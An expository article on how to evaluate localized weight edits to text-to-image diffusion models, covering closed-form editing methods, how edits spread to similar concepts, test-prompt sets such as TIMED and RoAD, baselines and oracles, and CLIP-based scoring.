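# Measuring specificity, generalization and side effects of localized text-to-image edits

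## What a localized edit changes and what must be tested

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn associations such as making roses red and chief executives male when the prompt specifies neither color nor gender. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found female figures in only 4% of the images that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, produced for "A photo of a CEO".

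A localized edit tries to change one such association after training. It alters a small set of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) at a site that earlier analysis has linked to the concept, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is useful because retraining takes a lot of time and energy, and a provider that wants blue roses in its game world cannot count on every user to type the word "blue".

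If a model is edited to make roses blue, one image of a blue rose is weak evidence that the edit worked. The model may still draw red roses for "a field of roses", or it may now draw blue poppies. Both failures come from how the model uses the prompt to generate the image.

### From prompt to image

Generation begins with the text encoder, a network that splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In this encoder, attention is one-way, so a token's embedding can carry information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. The embedding of "roses" in "a pack of blue roses" therefore differs from the one in "a pack of roses" because it includes some information from "blue".

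The image starts as random noise determined by a number called the seed. A denoising network, which in Stable Diffusion is a UNet, then removes the noise gradually, over 50 steps by default in version 1.4. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed representation, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. With the same prompt, seed and settings, the model produces the same image, so an evaluator can run the edited and unedited models from the same noise and compare their images.

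Text enters the denoising network at its cross-attention layers. Each of these layers has two matrices, W_K and W_V, that multiply every token embedding to produce a key and a value. The layer also computes a query for each position in the half-finished image. The better a token's key matches the query at some position, the more weight that token receives there, and the layer's output at that position is the weighted average of all the values. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices Q, K and V, and m the length of a key:

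M = softmax(QKᵀ/√m),  output = MV

Softmax turns the raw match scores into weights that add up to one.

Queries change at every step as the image takes shape. Keys and values depend on the text alone, so a change to W_K and W_V alters what a word contributes at every step of every image. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit these matrices for that reason. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters.

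Some newer models take in the prompt differently. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) studies three models that replace the UNet with a transformer, a network made mostly of attention layers. One of them, PixArt-α, still uses cross-attention. Another, FLUX, keeps a separate branch for the prompt, updates it from block to block and merges it with the image through shared attention. The text input to a late FLUX block is therefore not a fixed embedding, so the argument for editing purely textual matrices does not directly apply.

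### Locating a site and choosing an edit

Researchers locate a site by intervening on a running model and observing how the image changes. One technique, causal tracing, came from work on language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the city of the Space Needle. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted it to images in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They ran Stable Diffusion once normally and once with noise added to the embedding of the subject, say "Van Gogh", which spoils the style. Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time copying one layer's activations from the normal run. If the style returned, they counted that layer as causal for it. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei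 and colleagues (2024) added no noise. They fed a few adjacent cross-attention layers the embedding of a different prompt, with "painting" in place of the artist, and looked for the smallest group of layers whose swap removed the style. Zarei and colleagues rank blocks by how much the concept's tokens contribute to the image through attention, then check the top blocks with a similar swap to a neutral prompt.

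All of these interventions change activations, the numbers that pass through the network during one run, whereas an edit changes weights. An edit may therefore work poorly at a site that these interventions locate. In the DeepFloyd model, for example, closed-form edits did not work well at the sites located by the 2024 swaps. Even when an edit succeeds, a separate experiment is needed to test whether it succeeded because it was made at the located site.

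What counts as success depends on the purpose of the edit, and edits in the literature have three main purposes. One is to change a default, an attribute that the model fills in when the prompt doesn't specify it. The source prompt ("a pack of roses") is the one whose output should change, and the destination prompt ("a pack of blue roses") describes the wanted output. Orgad and colleagues also applied their method to the gender of professions. The target there was an even split over many images, so a single image could not show whether the edit had worked.

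An edit can also update a fact, changing who or what a description refers to. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits a model so that "The Prince of Wales" produces pictures of Prince William instead of Prince Charles. After the edit, "Heir apparent to the British throne" should also produce pictures of William, while "Prince Charles" should still produce pictures of Charles.

The remaining purpose is to remove a concept, which is usually called concept erasure. The edit replaces the concept with something generic. To remove Van Gogh's style, for example, researchers map prompts that name him to prompts for a plain painting. Testing this is awkward because the edit counts as successful when the style no longer appears, which is also true of a badly damaged model that produces nothing recognizable.

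### The closed-form edit

Orgad and colleagues named their method TIME, for Text-to-Image Model Editing. It takes a source prompt and a destination prompt and pairs up their shared tokens. Write cᵢ for the embedding of the i-th token in the source prompt, and c∗ᵢ for the embedding of the same token in the destination prompt. TIME discards the embedding of the extra word "blue", since the later tokens already carry its influence. The key that the unedited layer gives the destination token is k∗ᵢ = Wc∗ᵢ, where W stands for the original W_K. The method then looks for a new matrix W′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

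Σ |W′cᵢ − k∗ᵢ|² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The sum runs over the tokens of the source prompt and measures how far each source token still lands from its destination key. The second term measures how far the whole matrix has moved, as the sum of the squared changes in its entries. The penalty λ, a positive number, sets the price of moving it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the exact minimum in one formula:

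W′ = (λW + Σ k∗ᵢcᵢᵀ)(λI + Σ cᵢcᵢᵀ)⁻¹

Here cᵢᵀ is the embedding written as a row, so k∗ᵢcᵢᵀ and cᵢcᵢᵀ are matrices; I is the identity matrix, and ⁻¹ is the inverse, which exists for every positive λ. The value matrix W_V is edited the same way, with destination values in place of destination keys. A large λ keeps W′ close to W and makes the edit weak, while a small λ moves the source tokens almost all the way to their destinations. The edit needs no training loop, and each layer has its own independent solution. The edit took about 0.4 seconds in total on a single consumer graphics card.

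Several other editors solve the same kind of problem elsewhere in the model. DiffQuickFix, which Basu and colleagues based on their 2023 tracing results, applies the formula to one matrix in the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, which processes the prompt before the denoising network receives it. LocoEdit, introduced with the 2024 swaps, edits the cross-attention keys and values, but only in the located layers, which are two adjacent ones in Stable Diffusion 1.5. It also uses only the embedding of the subject's last token. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure on DeepFloyd to that choice, since DeepFloyd's text encoder has two-way attention and spreads information about the subject across other tokens.

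ReFACT, a closely related method, changes one matrix in a later layer of the text encoder, or 0.24% of the parameters. It first searches for the best new value by numerical optimization, then inserts that value with a closed-form formula from ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing language models.

Closed-form edits remain in use. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE, 2023) added a list of concepts to preserve. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) traces UCE to TIME and to MEMIT, a successor of ROME that makes many edits at once. *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on the same loss and repeats the update to produce a sparse matrix (one with many zeros). *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes both UCE and LocoEdit among its comparison methods, on the grounds that they suit any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

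### How far the edit spreads

The penalty term discourages change in general. It contains no information about which other words ought to stay as they were, and a short calculation makes the consequence visible. Take the simplest case, with a single source embedding c and a single destination key k∗. The first bracket of the formula can then be rewritten:

λW + k∗cᵀ = W(λI + ccᵀ) + (k∗ − Wc)cᵀ

Multiplying on the right by the inverse of (λI + ccᵀ) leaves W plus a correction, (k∗ − Wc)cᵀ(λI + ccᵀ)⁻¹. And because cᵀ(λI + ccᵀ) equals (λ + |c|²)cᵀ, the last part of that correction is just cᵀ/(λ + |c|²). For any other embedding d, the edited layer therefore gives

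W′d = Wd + (k∗ − Wc)(c·d)/(λ + |c|²)

The vector k∗ − Wc is the full change from the old key to the destination key. Every embedding d in the vocabulary moves along this one direction, by an amount that depends on d only through the dot product c·d, which measures similarity for vectors of equal length.

In an example with invented numbers, all embeddings have length one, λ is 0.1, and the edit maps "dog" to "green dog". The source word has similarity 1 to itself, so it moves by 1/1.1, or 0.91 of the full change. If "puppy" has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog" and "truck" has 0.1, then "puppy" moves by 0.73 and "truck" by 0.09, as intended. But if "wolf" also has a similarity of 0.8, it moves by 0.73 as well, even though the edit was not meant to change it.

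Changing λ cannot separate "puppy" from "wolf". Raising λ to 1 shrinks the shift to 0.50 for "dog" and to 0.40 for both "puppy" and "wolf". An edit of any strength shifts a paraphrase and a neighbor equally if they are equally similar to the source, even though only the paraphrase should change.

A list of concepts to preserve breaks the tie only for the concepts on the list. Suppose the loss gains a term that penalizes any change in the key of "wolf", λ stays at 0.1, and "puppy" and "wolf" have a similarity of 0.64 to each other. The shift of "wolf" then falls from 0.73 to 0.14. The shifts of "dog" and "puppy" also drop, to 0.81 and 0.65, so protecting "wolf" weakens the edit. If "fox" is as similar to "dog" and to "wolf" as "puppy" is, it also moves by 0.65, because it is not on the list. Testing UCE or one of its descendants only on the preserved concepts will therefore understate the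 edit's side effects. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) warns that editing one concept can disrupt others, and its debiasing procedure adds each finished concept to the preservation list before the next round.

ROME uses a different safeguard. It weights similarity using C, a matrix of statistics from Wikipedia text, so that directions common to many texts count for less. The edit still changes the outputs for two keys equally if they have the same weighted similarity to the source.

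The calculation also matters for choosing where to edit, because two words may be close together at one place in the text encoder and far apart at another. DiffQuickFix compares vectors inside the encoder's first layer, while TIME compares its final embeddings. LocoEdit edits fewer layers, which doesn't change the ratio between paraphrase and neighbor within each edited layer. Editing fewer layers can still help if the unedited layers do more to keep the neighbor unchanged than to keep the paraphrase unchanged, but that has to be tested by experiment.

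These examples cover one linear layer and one embedding. Real prompts have several tokens, and each contributes its own direction of change. Real embeddings also have norms much larger than one. In the gender experiments, Orgad and colleagues moved the share of women among pictured farmers from 2.4% to about 50% with λ at 20,000, which would have left the layer almost unchanged if the embeddings had unit length. Most important, the computation after this layer is nonlinear. The softmax, the later layers and the 50 denoising steps can amplify or absorb a shift, and since "puppy" and "wolf" start from different keys, the same displacement may turn one green and leave the other grey. The algebra gives a reason to expect unwanted changes to neighboring concepts, but it cannot predict how many wolves a given model will draw green.

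### The four questions

Evaluation has to cover four things: whether the edit worked on the exact wording that produced it (efficacy), whether it holds for related wordings (generality, the score for generalization), whether it spares what should stay the same (specificity), and whether the model still makes good pictures overall. The table applies these criteria to one edit from the TIME paper, alongside the nearest measure from language-model editing.

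| Question | Prompts | For the edit "a dog" → "a green dog" | Counterpart in Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The exact source prompt | "A dog" gives a green dog | The edited statement |
| Generality | Related prompts that the edit did not use | "A puppy" and "a pixel art of a dog" come out green | Paraphrases of the statement |
| Specificity | Prompts that should not change | "A cat" and "a wolf" do not come out green | The same relation for nearby subjects |
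| Overall quality | General photo captions | Pictures stay as realistic and as true to their captions as before | Fluency of the generated text |

The results of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL show why a single score is not enough. They inserted false facts and measured how often the model then ranked the new answer above the true one. A constrained form of fine-tuning, which limits how far any weight can move, succeeded on 99.1% of the edited statements but only 48.7% of the paraphrases, so it had changed the response to one wording more than the fact itself. A version of MEND, an editor that uses an auxiliary network to predict weight changes, scored 100% on the statements and 97.0% on the paraphrases. But on nearby subjects whose answers should not have changed, the model still ranked the true answer higher in only 5.5% of cases, down from 78.1% before the edit. ROME scored 100%, 96.4%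 and 75.4% on the same three measures.

Meng and colleagues also concluded that randomly chosen facts are not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit is most likely to affect nearby subjects. On an older benchmark that checks each edit against one random unrelated fact, accuracy barely changed after editing with standard MEND, from 24.2% to 24.1%. On nearby subjects, the score fell from 78.1% to 37.9%. The spread formula implies the same pattern, since a word with almost no similarity to the source hardly moves.

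Orgad and colleagues adopted efficacy, generality and specificity from this literature and added two standard checks on ordinary captions, FID and the CLIP score. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) is a distance between the feature statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. The CLIP score uses CLIP to measure the similarity of an image and its caption. Editing again affected close neighbors more than unrelated material. Specificity on close neighbors fell from 90% to 68%, while FID went from 12.67 to 12.10 and the CLIP score from 31.24 to 30.88. Someone who ran only the caption checks would have concluded that the edit had almost no side effects.

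Quality scores can also miss the kind of damage they are meant to measure. In the language-model work, 15 volunteers judged ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the constrained fine-tuning, although the two methods had almost the same automatic fluency scores.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the evaluator can check directly whether "Paris" is now more likely than "Seattle". An image model doesn't provide a comparable probability for "green", so the evaluator has to generate a sample of images from different seeds and have a person or another model decide what each one shows. That judge's mistakes affect every score in the table.

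## Writing the test prompts and setting the controls

Before generating any images, an evaluator has to decide which prompts to run and what the edited model should draw for each one. The table lists these choices for the edit "a dog" → "a green dog". The puppy, bulldog, angry-dog, pixel-art, cat, fox and wolf prompts come from TIMED, the test set that Orgad and colleagues built for their TIME method. The other prompts illustrate groups that this TIMED entry leaves out.

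| Group | Example prompts | Wanted result | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | "A dog" | Green | The edit did not work even on its own wording |
| Paraphrases | "A canine" | Green | The edit changed a word more than a concept |
| Subtypes | "A puppy", "a bulldog" | Green | The edit does not reach the kinds of dog |
| New moods and styles | "An angry dog", "a pixel art of a dog" | Green | Other words in the prompt weaken the edit |
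| Composed scenes | "A dog next to a white horse" | Green dog, white horse | The color leaks, or an object disappears |
| Explicit exceptions | "A brown dog" | Brown | The edit overrides what the user asked for |
| Near neighbors | "A wolf", "a fox", "a cat" | Unchanged | The edit spreads to similar concepts |
| Shared words | "A hot dog" | Unchanged | The edit spreads through the wording |
| Far neighbors | "A parrot" | Unchanged | The edit affects animals in general |
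| Unrelated captions | "A kitchen with a wooden table" | Unchanged | The edit has damaged the whole model |

Prompts that place the edited object in a larger scene matter because an edit can change the object as intended but ruin the rest of the picture. Arad and colleagues fine-tuned one matrix of the text encoder to make the Tower of Pisa look like the Eiffel Tower. The prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" then produced a tower but no couple, a failure that a test on the tower alone would have missed.

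Test prompts that share a word with the source prompt need their own group, because some edits affect prompts with the same words but hardly affect prompts with related meanings. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (He, Zhang and Zhao, 2024) introduced EmbEdit, which changes only the embedding of the edited word at the text encoder's input. A prompt without that word produces the same image as before, so an edit to "dog" cannot change the image for "a wolf". But editing "ice cream" to "strawberry ice cream" also turned the ice in "a bucket of ice" red. With this method on Stable Diffusion 1.4, specificity on TIMED fell from about 89% to 77%, presumably because of test prompts that share a word with the source.

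In their gender experiments, Orgad and colleagues tested whether edited models still followed prompts that specified the other gender. Prompts of the form "a female [profession]" produced women in 100% of images before they edited professions toward men, and in 99.7% afterwards. Edits toward women interfered more, reducing the share of "a male [profession]" images that showed men from 94% to 88.4%.

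A prompt used to make the edit cannot test generality, and a high score on it is evidence only of efficacy. This is easy to overlook because several methods use more than one wording to make an edit. TIME adds versions of the source and destination prompts that begin "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". ReFACT averages the subject's representation over several prompts, such as "An image of the President of the United States".

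### A TIMED entry and a RoAD entry

TIMED has 147 entries. Each has a source and a destination prompt for making the edit, and ten test prompts: five "positives" that should change and five "negatives" that should not. In the dog entry, the positives are "a puppy", "an angry dog", "a bulldog", "a chihuahua" and "a pixel art of a dog", and the negatives are "a cat", "a bunny", "a hyena", "a fox" and "a wolf". Every test prompt also has a destination version, such as "a green puppy" or "a green wolf", so that a judge can decide which of the two versions fits an image better.

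Arad and colleagues collected the 100 entries of RoAD, the Roles and Appearances Dataset, by hand and in the same format. Some entries change who fills a role and others change how a thing looks, though the paper's counts for the two kinds, 46 and 64, add up to 110. In the entry that changes "The Prince of Wales" from Prince Charles to Prince William, four of the positives put the same phrase in a new setting (in the park, in a carriage, greeting the people, and standing on the balcony). Only "Heir apparent to the British throne" does not use the phrase.

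The two entries therefore test very different things under the name "generality". An edit that responded only to the exact phrase "The Prince of Wales" would still score 80% for generality on the RoAD entry. An edit that responded only to the separate word "dog" would score 40% on the TIMED entry, because "puppy", "bulldog" and "chihuahua" do not contain it. If these entries are typical, generality on RoAD mostly measures whether an edit still works when the scene changes, and generality on TIMED mostly measures whether it extends to related words. Neither entry includes a prompt that places the edited subject beside a second object with its own color or identity.

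The RoAD negatives are "Prince Charles", "The Queen", "Prince Harry", "Duke of Edinburgh" and "Duchess of Cambridge". "Prince Charles" is the most informative because the edit should take away only his title, so prompting with his name should still produce him. Appearance edits don't allow this check. If "apple" now means something that looks like an avocado, there is no other name to use in a prompt for the old apple.

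Role prompts also need a separate description of the old result. "The Prince of Wales in the park" names neither man, so RoAD pairs it with "Prince Charles in the park" for the old result and "Prince William in the park" for the new one. In TIMED, by contrast, "a puppy" can serve as both the prompt and the description of the unedited result.

Negatives about people go out of date, which can confuse a human judge. For example, a model trained before September 2022 learned "The Queen" as Elizabeth II. The correct result for a negative is whatever the unedited model generated, even if it is now out of date.

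### Baseline and oracle

A generality of 60% could be mediocre or close to perfect, depending on what the model did before the edit and what it can do at all. Orgad and colleagues measure both using the unedited model. For the baseline, they give it the source version of every test prompt. For the oracle, they give it the destination version of each positive, such as "a green puppy". For negatives, both use the same plain prompt, such as "a wolf", so specificity has a single reference value.

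The baseline is necessary because the unedited model's rate is seldom 0% or 100%. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing what should replace an erased concept, measured how often CLIP recognized a dog in images generated from synonyms and variants of "dog". The rate was 64% for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 49% after one weak erasure setting. Without the baseline, a reader might conclude that this setting had removed about half of the dogs, when it had lowered the rate by 15 percentage points.

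Baselines also differ between prompts about the same concept. In the gender experiments, the unedited model generated women in 36% of images for "A painting of a baker" and 76% for "a baker in the workplace". Comparing the unedited model on one of these prompts with the edited model on the other would show a large effect even if the edit did nothing. Assumptions about the model's default can be wrong too. Orgad and colleagues took their stereotypes from a list based on US labor statistics, which labeled tailors as stereotypically female. The model generated mostly men, so they had to reverse that label.

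The oracle is needed because a model will sometimes fail to follow even an explicit instruction, and because the judge will sometimes misclassify a correct image. Small samples also add error. Orgad and colleagues scored gender balance as |F − 50|/50, where F is the percentage of women, so an even split scores 0. Their oracle, which put "male" or "female" into each prompt at random, scored 0.142. They computed the measure on 40 images at a time, from five test prompts with eight seeds each. With that many images, a perfectly fair model would score about 0.13 on average by chance alone. Most of the oracle's apparent bias could therefore be sampling noise, and an edited model could not be expected to reach 0 either.

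It is better to treat the oracle as a reference point, although Orgad and colleagues describe it as an upper bound for editing from text. ReFACT's efficacy on TIMED was 98.2%, compared with 97.0% for the oracle. That gap is within the spread across seeds, but an edit could in principle express an attribute more strongly than the prompt does.

Removal edits can also have an oracle. For removing Van Gogh's style, the oracle is the unedited model prompted with "a painting". The judge scores its images for resemblance to Van Gogh, which gives a baseline for prompts that don't mention him. An edited model that scores far below this baseline may be producing images that hardly resemble paintings.

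### What the oracle filter removes

Orgad and colleagues filtered the 147 entries before scoring TIME. They generated 24 images from the unedited model for each positive's destination prompt and used CLIP to check whether each image fitted the destination text better than the source text. They dropped the 43 entries for which fewer than 80% of the images did, leaving 104.

The filter makes the comparison between editing methods fairer. TIME receives only text, so it can redirect a prompt toward something the model can already draw, but it cannot teach the model to draw anything new. If Stable Diffusion cannot draw an object in the requested color when prompted for it directly, we learn nothing about the editing method when an edit toward that color fails.

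The filtered score is too optimistic, though, as an estimate of how often an edit request will succeed. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the oracle's performance and TIME's success, so editing probably does worst on the dropped entries. TIME's efficacy was 88% on the 104 remaining entries, but it would be 62% over all 147 if every dropped edit failed. Although that bound is pessimistic, the possible gap is a reason to report the share of entries retained, here 71%, alongside the score.

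The 80% threshold can also let weak prompts through. If it applies to all of an entry's images together, as the description suggests, an entry can pass when four of its positive prompts always work and the fifth never does. The negative prompts have no comparable check, so an entry stays in the set even if the unedited model draws hyenas poorly or CLIP confuses them with green ones. This is partly why specificity starts at about 90% rather than 100%.

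The filter and the final evaluation both use CLIP, so the filter removes edits that CLIP has trouble recognizing as well as edits that the model has trouble drawing. Orgad and colleagues made a similar choice in the gender experiments. They left out professions for which the model did not draw people, such as "accountant", and they left out "mover" because CLIP could not classify the gender of the figures.

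The list of 104 entries is specific to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Orgad et al. say that the failures would differ for another model, but He et al. used the same list for Stable Diffusion XL. They measured a new baseline and oracle, and the XL oracle reached about 95% for generality, so the retained entries suited that model too. But XL may be able to draw some of the 43 dropped entries, which they did not test. A newer model needs its own filter, starting from the full 147 entries. To compare two models, an evaluator can use the entries that pass both filters and report how many each filter removes.

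### Prompt sets for removing styles and objects

Work on concept erasure started from simpler prompt sets. To test DiffQuickFix, Basu and colleagues reused the prompts that Kumari and colleagues assembled in 2023 for *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. The set covers five artists (Van Gogh, Monet, Salvador Dali, Greg Rutkowski and Jeremy Mann) and five objects or characters (cat, grumpy cat, Nemo, R2D2 and Snoopy). The prompts vary the wording around each name, as in "Rocks in the ocean, in the style of Monet", "a nemo in a fishbowl" and "I wish I had a cat". Basu and colleagues added five facts, including the president of Brazil and the captain of the England Test cricket team.

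These sets have positives but no matched negatives. To look for side effects, Basu and colleagues removed one concept and tested the others on the list, which they called surrounding concepts. After removing Van Gogh, they tested four other artists, R2D2, Nemo, Snoopy, cats and grumpy cats. The CLIP scores hardly changed. That is reassuring about Monet, but removing Van Gogh was unlikely to affect R2D2 anyway. Gauguin and Cézanne would have been closer comparisons, and both appear on a longer list of 50 artists whose styles Basu and colleagues removed together in another experiment.

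A matched negative would change only the name. "A painting of a river in the style of Monet" could go with "A painting of a river in the style of Renoir", so that any difference in damage comes from the artist and not from the scene. The only close match in the original set is between cats and grumpy cats, which share sentences such as "a cat perched atop a bookshelf". But a grumpy cat is a cat, so an edit that removes cats should also remove grumpy cats. Under the rule of testing every other concept on the list, this would count as damage.

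Prompts that name the concept also fail to test indirect requests. Basu and colleagues tried a few indirect prompts by hand after removing Van Gogh's style. The style did not appear for "A house in the style of tormented Dutch artist" or the misspelling "van gog", but it did for "Starry night painting". Zhang and colleagues report a similar problem with objects: a model that no longer responds to "blood" may still draw bloodlike stains for prompts about wounds. A test set for erasure should include titles, nicknames, misspellings and typical settings as well as the name.

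### Who decides what counts as a neighbor

The same indirect prompt can test either generalization or specificity, depending on the aim of the edit. When Basu and colleagues replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts about the scenery of Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. That is a failure to generalize if the aim is to keep the tower out of every image, but it is arguably correct if the aim is to change what the words "Eiffel Tower" mean.

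The best-known dispute comes from the TIME experiments on professions. When Orgad and colleagues edited "physician" to balance the genders, images of surgeons and neurologists also changed, which they presented as successful generalization. When they edited "software developer" toward women, the share of women among CEOs also rose, and they called it debatable whether this was desirable. Surgeons are physicians, so it seems reasonable for the first edit to affect them. A CEO is not a kind of software developer, but someone who wants to reduce gender stereotypes in general may still welcome the change for CEOs, while someone who wants to correct only one profession would count it as a side effect.

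Test sets contain quieter versions of the same problem:

- He and colleagues illustrate their dataset with an edit from "bear" to "polar bear" and list "a panda" as a negative. Zoologists class the giant panda as a bear. "A koala", another negative in that entry, is a bear only in its nickname.
- TIMED contains edits for both "pedestal" and "plinth", and a wooden pedestal counts as a failure after an edit toward wooden plinths. Many people would call the two words synonyms.
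- Arad and colleagues changed the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden and then tried "a president". Before the edit a few seeds had produced Trump. After it, those seeds produced a generic president who was neither man, and it isn't obvious whether the change is an improvement, a side effect or neither.

The pedestal problem created conflicts when He and colleagues applied many edits to one model. If one edit is meant to make pedestals wooden and another to make plinths wooden, both words are targets and neither can serve as a negative for the other. Removing these conflicts reduced their 104 entries to 77.

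TIMED and RoAD use neighbors that the researchers chose themselves, guided by a general idea of closeness. Recent work, including the 2025 erasure benchmarks SEE and EraseBench, tries to make the choice more systematic. Zhang and colleagues define a relation they call sibling exclusive, in which two concepts share a parent category but have core attributes that exclude each other. They use it to choose the replacement for an erased concept and the concepts to preserve. They evaluate each of nine objects on the target itself, three to five synonyms or variants, three to five close neighbors written by a language model, and eight random concepts, with 200 images for each. Including random concepts helps separate local spread from general damage, and in their experiments the close neighbors were damaged more than the random ones.

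The sibling relation settles some of the disputed cases. A grumpy cat sits below "cat" in the hierarchy and a panda sits below "bear", so both are subtypes that should change. A pedestal and a plinth do not exclude each other, so neither is a fair negative for the other. The surgeon remains difficult, because some hierarchies put surgeons under doctors and others list surgeons and physicians side by side. The rule makes this a dispute about the hierarchy instead of the prompt, and the hierarchy may never have been written down if a language model proposed the concepts.

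A sibling rule also finds only one kind of neighbor. It would miss "a bucket of ice" for an edit to "ice cream", or Paris for an edit to the Eiffel Tower. If a language model writes both the preservation list and the test neighbors, the same concepts may appear in both. An evaluator should remove any shared concepts from the test.

No rule will resolve every case, so it is safest to sort the prompts before seeing any edited images. Prompts on which reasonable people disagree can go on a third list, with results reported separately. Researchers who sort the prompts afterward can too easily count a change to the surgeon as generalization when it helps their own method's score and as a side effect when a rival method produces it.

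### Shared seeds and separate validation entries

Arad and colleagues started every edit from a clean copy of the model and generated one image per prompt for each of 25 seeds, numbered 0 to 24. With 11 prompts per entry, that makes 275 images per edit. Orgad and colleagues used 24 seeds per prompt.

Using the same seeds before and after the edit pairs each original image with its edited counterpart. If 2 of 24 wolves look green before an edit and 5 look green after it, the difference could easily be luck when the seeds differ. With shared seeds, the evaluator can look at the individual wolves that changed and see whether the edit added green fur or moved a grey wolf onto green grass. Everything else has to stay fixed too, including the number of denoising steps, the image size and the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image.

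Pairs can also expose changes that neither positives nor negatives would catch. When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to edit a celebrity to wear glasses, it sometimes changed the whole face. A judge who only checks for glasses would mark the image as correct, but the new face is obvious next to the unedited image from the same seed. However, even with the same seed, a slight change in the text representation can shift the pose or background, so a difference between paired images is a reason to look more closely but does not prove damage.

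Using more seeds does not make up for testing a small number of edits. The standard deviations that Orgad and colleagues report show how much the average over all 104 edits varies from seed to seed, but not how much it would vary with a different set of 104 edits. The variation between sets is the larger uncertainty for anyone planning a new set.

Settings such as λ or the layer to edit should be tuned on separate prompts, because tuning them on the test entries would inflate the score. TIMED has eight additional entries for this purpose, and RoAD sets aside 10 of its 100. On TIMED's eight, Arad and colleagues chose layer 9 of the text encoder, which had a combined generality and specificity score of 0.817, while layer 10 scored 0.816. On RoAD's ten, they chose layer 7. Results from such very small sets are enough to pick a workable setting, but they are poor evidence that one layer is better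 than its neighbor.

A single validation prompt is weaker still. For each profession, Orgad and colleagues searched for the edit strength λ that brought "A photo of a [profession]" to between 45% and 55% women. On the five test prompts for "teacher", which were not used to choose λ, the edit overshot this range, reducing the share of images showing women from 85% to 35%.

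## Scoring images with CLIP

CLIP was the main automatic metric in the early work on TIME, ReFACT, DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit, because people can't check tens of thousands of images for every comparison. To compare an image with a text, an evaluator turns each into a vector, using CLIP's image encoder and text encoder, and computes the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way, but even a good match between image and caption rarely exceeds 0.4.

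Evaluators either report the cosine directly, as a similarity score, or compare one image with two texts and record which text has the higher cosine. The DiffQuickFix and LocoEdit results are mostly similarity scores. The efficacy, generality and specificity scores for TIME and ReFACT come from the two-text comparison.

### The similarity score

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) introduced the score in *CLIPScore* as a way to grade image captions without a human-written reference. For an image with vector v and a caption with vector c, they defined it as

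CLIP score = 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor 2.5 stretches the usual range of cosines, roughly 0 to 0.4, to a scale from 0 to 1. Many later papers omit this factor. Some report the raw cosine, and the software library that Arad and colleagues used multiplies the cosine by 100. The same image can therefore score 0.70, 0.28 or 28.

Scores also depend on which CLIP model computes them. For unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ordinary captions, Orgad and colleagues report a CLIP score of 31.24 and Arad and colleagues report 26.50, though both report the same FID. A score is comparable only with scores from the same CLIP model, and it should be reported with the unedited model's score.

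The CLIP score is most useful for the fact updates in the DiffQuickFix experiments. Basu and colleagues edited outdated facts, such as the president of the United States, and compared the images with a caption for the old fact and a caption for the new one. The score for the old fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The rise is more informative than the fall, because a ruined image would have become less similar to both captions.

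The averages don't show how many images changed. A mean rise of 0.07 could come from every image rising by 0.07, or from 70% of them rising by 0.10 and the rest staying the same. The difference between 0.29 and 0.28 also doesn't show that the new president is more recognizable than the old one was, because some texts have higher cosines than others even when the images match them equally well.

### Why a low score after a removal is ambiguous

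When an edit removes a concept, there is often no new fact whose score should rise. Basu and colleagues scored the edited model's images against the removed concept, such as "Van Gogh", and took a low score as the sign of a correct edit, although a badly damaged model also gets a low score.

In later experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues switched off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the located layers, choosing those whose activity differed most between prompts with and without an artist's name. The style faded further as they switched off more neurons, but image quality also got worse, so the lowest CLIP similarity to "style of Van Gogh" would not identify the best edit. They suggest that some of these neurons also carry information about other visual attributes.

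A small drop in the score is also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues found that LocoEdit reduced the score for objects by less than DiffQuickFix and two fine-tuning methods did. They argue that LocoEdit makes a finer edit, changing certain characteristics of the object instead of the whole object, and that this is enough to remove what is trademarked.

The argument is plausible because they replaced Snoopy with a dog, and a picture of an ordinary dog should still resemble "Snoopy" more than a picture of a teapot does. But if a large drop in CLIP score shows thorough removal and a small one shows precise removal, almost any drop counts in favor of the method.

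Two further measurements can separate these cases. The first, the removal oracle, is here the score of the unedited model's ordinary dog images against "Snoopy". The second is the score of the edited model's images against the replacement, "a dog". As an invented example, suppose the unedited model's Snoopy images score 0.30 against "Snoopy" and its ordinary dog images score 0.22. If the edited model's images also score 0.22 against "Snoopy", and score as high against "a dog" as the ordinary dog images do, the edit has probably replaced Snoopy with an ordinary dog. If they score 0.15 against both texts, they probably no longer show a dog.

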